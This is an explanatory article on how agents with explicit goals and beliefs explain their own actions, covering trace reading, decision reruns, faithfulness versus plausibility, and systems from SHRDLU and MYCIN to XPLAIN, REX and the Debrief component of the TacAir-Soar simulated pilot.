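# How agents with explicit goals and beliefs explain their own actions, from Soar's Debrief to belief-desire-intention agents

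## What it means for an agent to explain itself

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Agents control robots, fly simulated aircraft and carry out tasks on computer networks. Some agents store their goals, beliefs about the world and decisions as separate items that a person can read, and a few can use these items to answer the question "why did you do that?". The usual starting point for this work is Debrief, a component of a simulated fighter pilot, which Johnson described in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994). Most later systems follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, in which a programmer writes the agent in terms of beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). These terms refer to data, so a robot's "belief" that its battery is low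 is an entry in its memory, and the research does not depend on whether machines can believe things as humans do.

Suppose a robot sweeps the floors of an office building. On Monday at 14:32 it stops halfway down a corridor, turns round and drives back to its dock, and someone who works there asks why.

The robot's memory holds a goal (sweep the corridors), some beliefs (battery at 19%, dust bin half full) and two rules: if the battery reading is below 20%, go to the dock and recharge; if the dust bin is full, go to the dock and empty it. A fixed mechanism, which researchers call the architecture, compares the rules with the beliefs and picks a plan. On Monday the battery rule matched.

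Another engineer could build a robot that behaves in exactly the same way without storing explicit goals or beliefs. The motor-control code might check the battery by comparing two numbers and then discarding the result. Or the engineer could train a neural network to turn sensor readings straight into wheel speeds. The reason for going home would then be spread across many numerical weights, and no single weight need represent "battery low". Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft standard for transparent machines, give neural networks as an example of a system where transparency can be very hard to design in. One response is to split the work, as Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. In their design, a BDI agent makes the robot's high-level decisions and neural networks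 only do narrower jobs, such as classifying what a camera sees.

### Four ways to produce an answer

Suppose the office worker gets the reply "I returned to the dock because my battery was low." At least four quite different mechanisms could have produced it.

The robot could have read the reason from a trace. A trace, or log, is a time-ordered record of what an agent perceived, believed, chose and did. Monday's might contain these lines:

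```
14:31:40  action   sweep section 6
14:32:08  belief   battery = 19%
14:32:08  plan     return to dock   (condition: battery < 20%)
14:32:09  action   turn round
14:32:15  action   drive to dock
```

An explanation component starts at the action in question and works back to the plan that contained it, then to the condition that let the plan start, then to the belief that met the condition. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) first turns the whole log into a readable narrative and then keeps only the events with a causal link to the one the user asked about, so the sweeping of section 6 would be left out. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) requires time-stamped records of this kind because an agent's stored plans show only what it should do. The sweeping robot's rules contain two reasons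 for docking, and only the trace shows which of them applied on Monday. If the trace has no docking at the time the user mentions, the method does not look for a reason, and the right reply is that the robot did not dock then.

Rerunning the decision takes less record-keeping. The robot needs only a snapshot of the situation and a decision procedure that can run without moving the robot. The explanation component restores the robot's beliefs from 14:32 and checks that the procedure chooses the dock again. It then changes the battery level to 60% and reruns the procedure, which now chooses to keep sweeping. When it returns the battery to 19% and marks the bin as empty, the procedure still chooses the dock. So the battery level affected the decision, but the bin did not. Changing one factor and rerunning the decision is a counterfactual test. Debrief worked on the same principle, and Johnson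 counts a factor as critical if the decision would have been different without it.

A rerun can also show why an action that was never attempted would fail, which a trace can't show because it only records what happened. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a "dry run", in which the explanation component gives the agent an instruction that ought to fail and reports what blocked it. But a rerun can miss causes that a trace records. Suppose the battery is at 19% and the bin is also full. Changing either one alone still leaves the robot heading for the dock, so in a test that changes one factor at a time, neither appears to matter. The trace would still show the rule that sent the robot there.

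An outside observer, human or software, who can only watch can use neither method. The observer sees the robot sweep for three hours, turn round and dock, and explains this by the battery because such machines are known to go home to charge. An explanation is reconstructive when a separate process builds it afterwards, without access to the original reasoning. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, have a language model write explanations from observed states and actions alone, whatever sort of model drives the agent, and report that people found them as helpful as a human expert's. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, recorded 12 people thinking aloud while they played the arcade game Frogger. They collected 225 pairs of moves and remarks and used these to build training data for a neural network that turns game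 situations into similar remarks. They describe a rationalization as what a person might have said after making that move, which need not match how the software chose it.

The easiest method is to write the sentence in advance and attach it to the docking routine. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) calls this canned text. A programmer can change the code without changing the sentence, or the reverse, so nothing keeps the two in agreement. The programmer must also foresee every question. Suppose the robot originally had only the battery rule, and a technician later added the dust bin rule, which triggers the same docking routine, but forgot to update the sentence. The robot would then always give its battery as the reason for docking, even when the dust bin rule had triggered the routine.

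The four methods can't be told apart by their replies on Monday, but they give different replies on Thursday, when the robot docks with plenty of charge and a full bin.

| Method | What it draws on | Monday: battery 19%, bin half full | Thursday: battery 64%, bin full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | Entries from the time of the decision | "My battery was low" | "My dust bin was full" |
| Rerunning the decision | A saved situation and the decision procedure | "My battery was low" | "My dust bin was full" |
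| Outside reconstruction | Visible behaviour and general knowledge of such robots | "My battery was low" | Probably "My battery was low" |
| Canned text | A sentence attached to the docking routine | "My battery was low" | "My battery was low" |

A self-explanation is an account of why an agent acted, given by the agent or by a component with access to its records or decision process. Explanations produced by reading a trace or rerunning the decision clearly qualify. Canned text qualifies only in the weak sense that the robot prints it. An outside observer's account does not qualify, however good it is.

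### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which give the reasons that produced the action. Thursday's canned reply is plausible because it would satisfy almost anyone, but it is unfaithful because it gives the wrong reasons for the action.

An explanation can also be faithful without being believed. On Wednesday the battery sensor develops a fault and gives a reading of 19%, which sends the robot home. The trace reader prints "my battery was low", but the office worker doesn't believe it, because the robot left its charger only twenty minutes ago and the charge light on its case is still green. The explanation is faithful because the robot did go home in response to the reading, even though the reading was wrong. Faithfulness concerns the link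 between the stated reason and the action, so a faithful explanation can rest on a false belief. This explanation is useful to the technician who has to repair the robot, because it shows that the robot acted on a low battery reading.

How convincing an explanation sounds is poor evidence that it is faithful. An experiment by Ehsan and colleagues illustrates this, although they designed it to measure satisfaction. They showed 53 people videos of three robots that performed the same task identically and differed only in how they expressed themselves. One gave rationalizations, one announced its next move ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. People ranked the rationalizing robot significantly above both others, and one participant felt able to "get into" its mind. But the rationalizations came from a network that had learned to imitate human players, so the ranking cannot measure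 how much access people had to what went on inside the robots.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people should not judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the system well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. Software could highlight sensible-looking words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the answers and would do better for it, but the highlighting would not reflect how the software reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

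An agent with readable goals and beliefs can still explain itself unfaithfully. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. For example, the sweeping robot's logging code might record the last rule it compared with the beliefs instead of the one that matched. Monday's reply would then wrongly give the dust bin as the reason, even though anyone can read the robot's memory. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. "My battery was low" leaves out the 20% threshold and the unfinished corridor. That explanation is probably faithful enough for an office worker, but not for the engineer who is adjusting the threshold.

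An engineer can check the robot's explanation against the readable items in its memory. Nobody can yet do this directly with language models. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers therefore rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

### Causes and the designer's reasons

When the robot says "My battery reading fell below 20%", it is giving a cause, an event inside it that triggered the trip to the dock. If it says "So that I don't get stranded in a corridor", it is giving the designer's rationale, the reason an engineer wrote the rule. Both are proper answers to "why?", and the office worker may well prefer the second.

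Nothing in the robot's memory mentions getting stranded, though. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes this problem in a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. The program could describe its steps but could not justify them, meaning it could not explain why they were reasonable given the principles of medicine. Its programmers had used that medical knowledge to write it, but the program ran without it. Swartout compares it to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. A complete trace would not help, because it would record every step but not the reasons for them.

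The engineer could try to put the rationale into the robot. One way is to attach the words "to avoid getting stranded" to the battery rule, but that is canned text again, with the same tendency to drift from what the program does. Another is to store "do not run flat away from the dock" as a goal, and have the robot work out from its distance and rate of discharge when it must turn back. If that goal is deleted, the robot sweeps until its battery runs out. The designer's reason is now one of the causes of the robot's behaviour, so a trace can include it. This is a large part of the appeal of BDI agents, whose goals help to determine which plans run. But the trace still cannot explain why the engineer prefers an unswept corridor to a stranded robot, because that reason is not represented in the robot.

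### Who asks

People mostly ask for an explanation when something surprises them. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 volunteers short written scenarios about a kitchen robot. In one, the robot is told to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher and goes to the dishwasher first. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by about 3.3. The volunteers were reacting to descriptions, not to a real robot, but the finding fits the office, where someone who sees the robot dock every afternoon has no reason to ask.

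Other people ask for explanations as part of their job, and Johnson had two such groups in mind for the simulated pilot. Trainees want to learn how an expert behaves and why. The people who validate the simulation need to know whether the artificial pilot behaves as a human would. This is hard to judge from outside because the pilot's behaviour depends on how it assessed the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment. A merely plausible answer is nearly useless to validators, because they are looking for cases where the pilot does the right thing for the wrong reason.

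Yan and colleagues sort explanations into three levels, for developers, designers and end users. A developer debugging the sweeping robot would want to see which event triggered which plan, in the terms of the programming language, but this detail would confuse the other two groups. A designer would want to see the robot's beliefs and goals, and an end user would want to know what it is doing about the floors. The team's prototype produces the developer's and designer's versions but not yet the end user's, which requires knowledge of the setting that the logs do not contain. For the robot, that means knowledge of offices and of what people there expect from a machine that sweeps them.

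Inspectors ask about things that should never happen. Luckcuck and colleagues imagine a rover that patrols a store of nuclear waste. Its operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B, and the agent can answer from stored records that its sensors had reported an obstacle on the way to B. A nuclear inspector asks why it can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a storage drum, and wants to see the agent refuse. Showing that refusal takes the dry run, which they had designed but not yet built. A fire-safety inspector might similarly ask whether the office robot would ever park in front of an emergency exit, which can't be answered from a record of what it did on Monday afternoon.

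The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe sets separate levels of transparency for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. At level 3 for users, a robot must have a "why did you just do that?" function. For accident investigators, level 3 requires a log of the robot's high-level decisions as well as its sensor readings, commands and movements, and level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions. One of their two worked examples is a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. They judge that it does so few things that warning lights and sounds are enough for its users and a level 3 log is enough for investigators. With that log, an investigator could establish that the robot decided at 14:32 to dock, but would have to infer the reason from the battery readings.

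## Programs that answered "why" before Debrief, 1971 to 1992

SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT, recorded a reason next to each of its decisions. It worked in a simulated world of toy blocks on a table. A person typed commands and questions in English, and the program moved the blocks with a simulated hand, drew the result on a screen and typed its replies. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) explains how SHRDLU used the recorded reasons to answer "why" questions.

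### SHRDLU and its subgoals

SHRDLU carried out a command by breaking it into subgoals. To pick up a block with something on top, the grasping routine set the goal of clearing the block's top, which led to the goal of getting rid of the object there, and then to the goal of putting that object on the table. SHRDLU planned the whole sequence before the hand moved. It stored the larger steps as events, each with a start time, an end time and, as its reason, the name of the nearest remembered goal above it.

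In the sample dialogue, which *SHRDLU the Robot* reproduces, the user asks for a stack made of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. One of the red blocks has a green pyramid on it, so SHRDLU moves the pyramid out of the way before building the stack. Its record of that part of the work amounts to this:

```
stack up two red blocks and a green cube     (reason: a command)
    put the red cube on a large green cube
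        clean off the red cube
            get rid of the green pyramid
```

The user asks why SHRDLU picked up the green pyramid, and it types "to get rid of it". Asked why it did that, it replies "to clean off the red cube". Its answers to further questions mention the green cube and then the stack, and the last is "because you asked me to". Each answer moves one line up its record of events. The answering routine finds the event, looks up its reason and turns the reason into English, using a small program for each type of event. When the user asks why SHRDLU dropped a block that it had not dropped, it doesn't invent a reason but replies that it can't explain a non-existent event.

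These answers are faithful, since the goals they name are the ones that led to the moves, but they are limited. The command allowed either a green cube or a pyramid, and SHRDLU couldn't explain why it took a cube because its stored reasons referred only to higher goals. It also couldn't describe its methods in general. Winograd wanted it to answer questions like "How do you build stacks?" by converting its own programs into English, but he left that for future work.

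### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, had users with more at stake. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed it at Stanford in the 1970s, and Randall Davis developed its explanation facility. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues that began as a 1977 paper, says explanation was part of the original design because it would make the program's decisions acceptable to doctors.

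MYCIN held its medical knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules and reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism in a blood sample, it looked up the rules that drew conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. When it could not tell whether a condition held, settling that became a new goal, and MYCIN then tried the rules that bore on it or asked the doctor. Rule 037, in simplified wording, reads:

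```
IF    the organism is gram-negative (a staining test)
      and it is rod-shaped
      and it can grow with or without oxygen
      and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital
THEN  it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae (strength 0.8)
```

In the consultation that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists the three conditions it has already established, the fourth, which it is asking about, and the conclusion that would follow. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one goal and explains that Rule 003 uses the category to work out the organism's identity.

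The HOW command goes down the chain of reasoning. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the condition about oxygen, it cites Rule 027, which gave a strength of 0.8 to growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 to growth only without it. When the doctor asks how it established the staining result, MYCIN prints "You said so" and refers to question 11.

Both commands read a trace that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each entry records a goal, the rules MYCIN tried for it, and why any of those rules failed. This let MYCIN explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it answered that only Rule 033 could have pointed to that organism, and that the rule required a spherical shape, whereas the organism in this case was a rod.

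MYCIN generated its English explanations from the rules themselves. Its programmers composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into words. When someone changed a rule, the printed explanation changed with it, whereas canned text can become outdated. For the rule interpreter, the fixed machinery that picks the next rule to try, the programmers wrote what they knew about its behaviour into the explanation routines by hand. MYCIN did not read the interpreter's code, so if someone had changed that code and forgotten to update the routines, MYCIN could have given wrong explanations with no sign of the mistake.

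### What the rules left out

In MYCIN, WHY meant only "Which rule needs this information, and what does that rule conclude?" Davis had already pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer the question in any other sense. William Clancey learned how much this mattered when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a tutoring program named GUIDON.

One of MYCIN's rules is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey gives the reasons in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the edited text of a 1983 article. The drug binds in growing bones, which permanently blackens the teeth, and people find this undesirable. MYCIN had none of these steps, so it could quote the rule but could not explain the reason for it. The reasons are useful to doctors as well as students, because a doctor who knows that the harm is stained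 teeth can judge whether to accept it when a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work. Wallis and Shortliffe noticed a similar gap in a rule that pairs two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside, without mentioning that they work better together.

MYCIN's rules also didn't state its strategy, meaning its reasons for taking things in a certain order. Some rules check that the patient is over 17 before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic. This order keeps MYCIN from asking the doctor whether a toddler is an alcoholic, but the rule lists the two conditions without giving that reason. The order of the rules themselves was even less informative, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal by number, and the numbers reflected when someone had typed them in. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. If a student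 asked why alcoholism came first, that answer would be accurate but would teach nothing about medicine.

Clancey thought it was mostly wrong to call rules like these "compiled knowledge", as people often did, because the term implied that the experts had worked through the full argument and then written down a short version. Doctors who believed and followed a rule often could not explain why it was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. The steps missing from the program were often missing from the expert's thinking as well.

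Clancey later tried to supply the reasons behind MYCIN's rules. One program restated its 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection: a microbe enters the body, travels to the site and multiplies there. For a rule that links alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. A medical student would probably find that more useful than the rule. But MYCIN had only matched conditions and added up strengths, without reasoning about the mouth or lungs, so the explanation justified the rule but did not describe how the program reached its conclusion.

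A justification can be useful even if it is false. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Clancey notes that biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

Clancey built a successor, NEOMYCIN, to handle strategy. It kept the procedure for diagnosis in general rules, separate from the medical facts. By the time of *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey was less sure that a rule already has one correct justification to write down. People can give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, so Clancey now preferred to record why its makers had changed it and what had gone wrong with the earlier version.

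### Generating the program from its reasons

William Swartout's solution was to record the reasons while the program was being written. He had seen the need in the spring of 1979, when medical students and fellows tried the older digitalis program and asked questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program had no record of the reason, so Swartout himself explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

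XPLAIN, as Swartout describes it, writes the advisory program from two separate bodies of knowledge that people supply. The domain model contains facts, such as what causes what, and the domain principles are rules for acting on certain kinds of facts. XPLAIN uses the principles to refine an abstract goal step by step until it has working code.

For example, too much digitalis can cause other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which may set off a dangerous rhythm. Low potassium in the blood also makes this more likely. The domain model contains these facts. A principle might be to lower the dose of any drug when the patient's condition adds to one of its dangerous effects. XPLAIN combines the facts and the principle to generate code that checks the patient's potassium and lowers the dose if the potassium is low. It records how it derived the code, so when a doctor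 asks why the dose depends on potassium, it can explain the risk to the heart's rhythm. Because such principles are general, Swartout expected most of those written for digitalis sensitivity to work for other drugs with a new set of facts.

XPLAIN's reasons are much more likely to be faithful than the ones Clancey added, because XPLAIN used them to write the program. If someone deletes the fact about potassium and runs XPLAIN again, the potassium check should disappear. The method also addresses Clancey's concern that reasoning from first principles makes diagnosis slow. XPLAIN does that reasoning once, when it writes the code, so the finished program can run quickly.

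The drawback is that people must write out the medical knowledge and the principles before there is any program to explain. XPLAIN can use the record to justify the potassium check by citing the principle, but it can't justify the principle unless someone has supplied a reason for that too. It also couldn't answer some of the questions from 1979. When the older program asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, one user wondered whether "stable" included kidneys that were abnormal but not changing. Answering that would take a model of how the user understood the word, which XPLAIN didn't have.

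Swartout later developed the approach with Robert Neches and Johanna Moore in a framework called Explainable Expert Systems. They held that people can trust an explanation only if it is faithful to the program's reasoning.

### REX and the case for a separate explanation

Michael Wick and William Thompson rejected the assumption that an explanation should follow the program's own route. Their *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) argues that existing explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps, and so suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it. A good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information that the program never used. Wick and Thompson therefore treated explanation as a separate problem that needed its own knowledge of the subject, and their system, REX, worked this way. *Reconstructive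 expert system explanation* (1992) makes the same case at greater length.

One of MYCIN's consultations seems to support their argument strongly. In Clancey's transcript, MYCIN asks whether a patient with meningitis is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, and the doctor says no. MYCIN uses one rule to conclude that the patient's immune system is not suppressed, and another to conclude from this that the patient has not received corticosteroids, which are drugs that suppress the immune system. So Rule 543, which lists *E. coli* and two other bacteria as possible causes of meningitis in patients on steroids, does not apply.

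Medically, that chain runs backwards, since steroids weaken the defences. A doctor explaining the same result to a colleague might say, "Her defences seem normal, so I have no special reason to suspect the bacteria that usually live in the body." This explanation is shorter and easier to follow, and it connects the conclusion to something the colleague already understands. Wick and Thompson wanted a program to work out an account like this.

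But the doctor's version leaves out that MYCIN never asked about steroids. Suppose the patient does take them and the doctor forgot this when answering. A colleague who remembers the prescription will catch the mistake on reading "has not received corticosteroids" in the trace, but might see nothing wrong with the smoother account. This is the faithfulness objection, and it seems decisive wherever people use the explanation to check the program. A program can reach a conclusion through a faulty rule even when a good argument for that conclusion exists, and an explainer that looks for good arguments will tend to find that argument.

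The objection has less force when people only want to judge the conclusion. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes a tool that ignores the record of problem-solving and works out possible lines of reasoning that would support a plan for machining a part. A machinist deciding whether to follow the plan needs to know whether it makes sense, and a sound argument will do even if the planning program never used it. But that argument is little help to an engineer who wants to know whether the program will produce a safe plan next time.

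As Johnson points out, REX also needs a separate knowledge base for its explanations. This brings back an old maintenance problem, because someone has to update that knowledge base whenever the program's own knowledge changes, or the explanations will no longer match the program.

### When the world keeps moving

All these programs could easily recover the situation in which they had acted. In SHRDLU's world, only the robot changed anything and the clock advanced only when something moved, so a list of the robot's moves was enough to work out where every block had been at any earlier time. SHRDLU could therefore say what the red cube had supported before the robot cleared it off. The list would not have been enough if something else had also been moving the blocks. MYCIN paused whenever it asked a question, so the conditions that had prompted the question were still in memory when a doctor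 typed WHY.

A fighter pilot's situation changes within seconds. An aircraft that the pilot could not identify at one moment can be a known enemy the next. Nobody can interrupt an agent in mid-turn to type WHY, so the question comes later, when the beliefs behind the decision have changed. An agent that explains its action from its current beliefs will give reasons it did not have at the time. It must therefore either keep its past beliefs or be able to recover them, and it has to decide what is worth keeping while it is busy flying.

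Explanations of a simulated pilot's actions must also cover timing. If MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was because of how its rules were numbered, and the order mattered little. But if a simulated pilot fires now instead of ten seconds earlier, the delay may be the most important part of the decision, and the explanation has to identify what changed in those ten seconds.

Johnson doubted that the earlier remedies would work for a simulated pilot. Rule traces contained too much detail about the implementation and too little about the subject. XPLAIN had generated its digitalis program from stated principles, but generating a pilot that way would require agreement on the principles, and in 1994 researchers were still working out how to represent tactical knowledge. The agent also had to combine perception, planning, learning and geometric reasoning under severe time pressure,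 which made it hard to fit every part into one explainable design. Debrief explained the agent's actions after the flight.

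## Debrief, a simulated pilot that reran its own decisions, 1994

Debrief was part of TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated fighter aircraft in military exercises. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California wrote TacAir-Soar in Soar, an architecture for agents that hold their knowledge as if-then rules. After a flight, a user could ask why the simulated pilot had done something. Debrief then restored the situation the pilot had been in and had the pilot decide again.

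### Why the military wanted pilots it could question

In the early 1990s the US military was linking simulators across a network so that people at different bases could fight in the same virtual battle. Planners wanted battles with about 50,000 aircraft, vehicles and other participants but could afford only about 1,000 people, so software had to control the rest. Existing software could move a column of tanks from one point to another, but a human controller had to step in for anything complicated, and training a controller took about six months.

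TacAir-Soar's developers wanted it to fly whole missions alone, and to behave enough like a person that human pilots would respond to it as they would to each other. It received roughly the information a pilot gets in a cockpit, such as radar contacts, radio messages and altitude, as numbers and symbols, and sent back commands for heading, speed, radar and missiles. In November 1994 it took part in an exercise with about 2,000 participants, most of them simulated, and shot down some human pilots who were flying simulators. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and Nielsen, 1998) reports that in 1997 it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in an exercise that ran nonstop for 48 hours.

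After real pilots land, they describe the fight as they saw it and justify their main decisions in a debriefing. The developers expected the same of TacAir-Soar, a simulated pilot. If it shoots down an enemy aircraft, an observer can see the hit but not whether it identified the target first, as its orders required. A pilot that fires at anything within range would get the same result, but might shoot down an airliner on another flight.

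### How Soar decides

A Soar agent represents its current situation as a state, a set of attributes and their values. TacAir-Soar's state might record that a certain aircraft is hostile and that the pilot has contact with it. The agent changes its state, or acts on the world, by applying operators. An operator can be an outward action, such as firing a missile, or an inference, such as concluding that an aircraft is a threat.

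In Soar, some production rules propose operators that suit the current state, others create preferences among the proposed operators, and others carry out the selected operator. Every rule whose conditions match fires. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to select one operator, and the cycle starts again.

Sometimes the rules don't settle which operator to pick, or the one they pick takes several steps. Soar then creates a subgoal with a state of its own and a set of operators suited to it, which Soar's developers call a problem space. A pilot moving into a firing position might have all these operators selected at once, each serving the one above:

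```
execute the mission
    intercept the enemy aircraft
        use a missile
            get into firing position
                increase the sideways distance
                    turn to a new heading
```

The rules keep checking every level. If the enemy flees, the intercept ends and Soar discards the four lines beneath it. SHRDLU could answer "why" questions by moving up a list like this because it stored the list. TacAir-Soar's list kept changing during a fight, so answering questions about it after landing required some other record.

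Soar also learns, through a process called chunking. When a subgoal produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it to find which facts in the state above they depended on. It then writes a new rule, called a chunk, that leads straight from those facts to the result. The next time the same facts hold, the chunk fires and Soar doesn't need the subgoal. Chunking makes an agent faster with practice, and Debrief also used it to remember the flight and to work out explanations.

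### Remembering the flight

Johnson wanted a more economical record than a log of every rule that fired, because a typical TacAir-Soar run involved over 6,000 firings. The record also had to stay small in working memory, where Soar holds the current state, to avoid burdening the pilot during a fight.

Before the flight, a programmer specified for Debrief which attributes of the pilot's state could matter to an explanation, what kinds of value they took and how those values could change. The programmer also marked the operators that users might ask about, but didn't have to describe how the pilot used these attributes in its decisions, because Debrief would work that out by experiment.

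Each time the pilot applied a marked operator, Debrief added it to a list of events and noted every attribute whose value had changed since the previous event. It then built chunks that linked the changed values to the event, so it could delete the changes from working memory. The list of events stayed in working memory, which preserved their order. A typical run produced several hundred of these chunks. Later developers still complained that Debrief slowed the agent.

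A Soar agent can't read its own rules, so Debrief had to recover the pilot's memories by recognition. To find what the pilot had recorded about an aircraft at a given event, Debrief proposed the possible values of an attribute, and the chunk from the flight fired and picked out the value that went with that event. Debrief repeated this for each attribute and assembled the answers into a copy of the old state. Soar stored that copy as a chunk too, so a second question about the same event needed no reconstruction.

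Debrief could restore the state only at marked events, and only the attributes in the programmer's description. If the programmer left out an attribute that the pilot's rules used, the restored state would lack it, and later experiments could not show that it had mattered.

### Rerunning the decision

In Johnson's example, a fighter is flying loops over an area and scanning for enemy aircraft. It spots a bogey (an unidentified aircraft). An E2C, a radar aircraft that supplies information to fighters, confirms that the bogey is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys it with a missile and goes back on patrol.

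The user first asks Debrief to describe the mission by choosing a type of question in a window and pointing to the event it concerns. Debrief lists what happened in short first-person statements. The user selects one, "I started using my weapons", and asks for an explanation.

Debrief looks up the event, in which the pilot selected the operator Employ-Weapons in the problem space Intercept. At that moment the pilot had decided to intercept the bogey and had just chosen the path to follow, which TacAir-Soar calls the intercept geometry. Debrief restores the state from that moment.

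Debrief then checks whether the pilot would make the same choice again. It creates a subgoal containing a fresh copy of the Intercept problem space, puts the restored state into it and disconnects it from the simulator's sensors and controls, so nothing the pilot does in the rerun can move an aircraft. The pilot's own rules then run as they would in flight. Johnson calls this a mental simulation.

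During the rerun, extra rules track which operators the pilot selects. They sort operators into perceptions, which register something outside the pilot; conclusions, which draw an inference; and actions, which affect the world. Employ-Weapons is an action. If the pilot draws a conclusion first, the rerun continues, since a pilot may reach several conclusions before acting. If it chooses a different action, the rerun stops and Debrief records that action. In the example, the pilot selects Employ-Weapons first.

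There is a strong case that Johnson's method explains decisions faithfully, because the same rules make the decision in flight and in the rerun. If a programmer changed TacAir-Soar's tactics, Debrief would use the new ones in its next rerun without being changed itself.

The rerun was a subgoal and it produced a result, so Soar wrote a chunk. Johnson prints it, and in plain words it reads:

```
IF    the question is whether Employ-Weapons applies
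      and the problem space is Intercept
      and the state contains a bogey that is the primary threat
      and the bogey's intention is "known hostile"
      and the rules of engagement are satisfied for it
      and the intercept geometry is selected for it
      and there is contact with it
THEN  Employ-Weapons applies
```

The rules of engagement are the conditions under which the fighter may attack. The chunk doesn't include any of the pilot's individual rules, because chunking connects a result directly to the facts it depended on and leaves out the steps in between. Johnson used chunking to avoid the excessive programming detail in rule traces.

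### Finding which facts mattered

This chunk contains most of the explanation, but Debrief couldn't read it. Soar's designers prevented agents from inspecting their own rules because people have similar difficulty examining how their own memory works. An agent can find out what one of its rules does only by setting up a situation and seeing whether the rule fires.

Debrief therefore removed one attribute from the restored state and tested whether the pilot would still choose Employ-Weapons. If the pilot chose something else, that attribute was significant. When an attribute stood for something with parts, like the bogey, Debrief first removed the whole thing, then removed the parts one by one only if the decision had changed.

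The chunk lets Debrief test a state with dozens of attributes without rerunning the decision for each one. If Debrief removes the fuel level, which isn't one of the chunk's conditions, the chunk still matches and fires at once, so Soar never reaches an impasse and no rerun takes place. If Debrief removes the bogey's contact attribute, the chunk no longer matches, so Soar needs a subgoal and Debrief reruns the decision. Virtually every rerun therefore identifies an attribute that matters.

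To explain Employ-Weapons, Debrief reran the decision seven times on altered states. Two reruns established that the bogey was relevant, and five identified which of its attributes were. Johnson doesn't list the reruns individually, but the first two probably match the chunk's two references to the bogey, once as a bogey and once as the primary threat. The chunk tests only four of the bogey's own attributes, so one of the other five reruns is unexplained.

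When a rerun ended differently, it also showed what the pilot would have done instead. Debrief then looked for the conditions that led to that alternative, again by removing attributes. In the example, it reported that the pilot might have flown toward the bogey to shorten the distance. Such alternatives give a validator some idea of how the pilot would behave in slightly different fights, but they come only from the facts that Debrief happened to remove. None of the question types that Johnson describes let users name their own alternative, such as turning for home, and ask why the pilot had not chosen it.

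If Debrief deletes the fact that the rules of engagement are satisfied, the evidence for it is still in the state, so the pilot may reach the same conclusion again and fire. This could make it look as though the rules of engagement had no effect on the decision, so Debrief had to check whether a deleted fact had come back. Deleting facts can also produce a state that the pilot's rules were never meant to handle, and the pilot then gets stuck. Soar agents also get stuck during normal problem solving, which is how subgoals arise, so Debrief had to distinguish the two cases.

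Debrief saved its conclusions as further chunks. Some recorded the significant facts behind a decision, and others recorded an alternative and the situation that would have led to it. When a user asked about a different use of weapons in a similar situation, these chunks fired and Debrief needed reruns only for what had changed. Johnson reports that explanations became faster within a single mission, but had not yet measured whether the learning carried over between missions.

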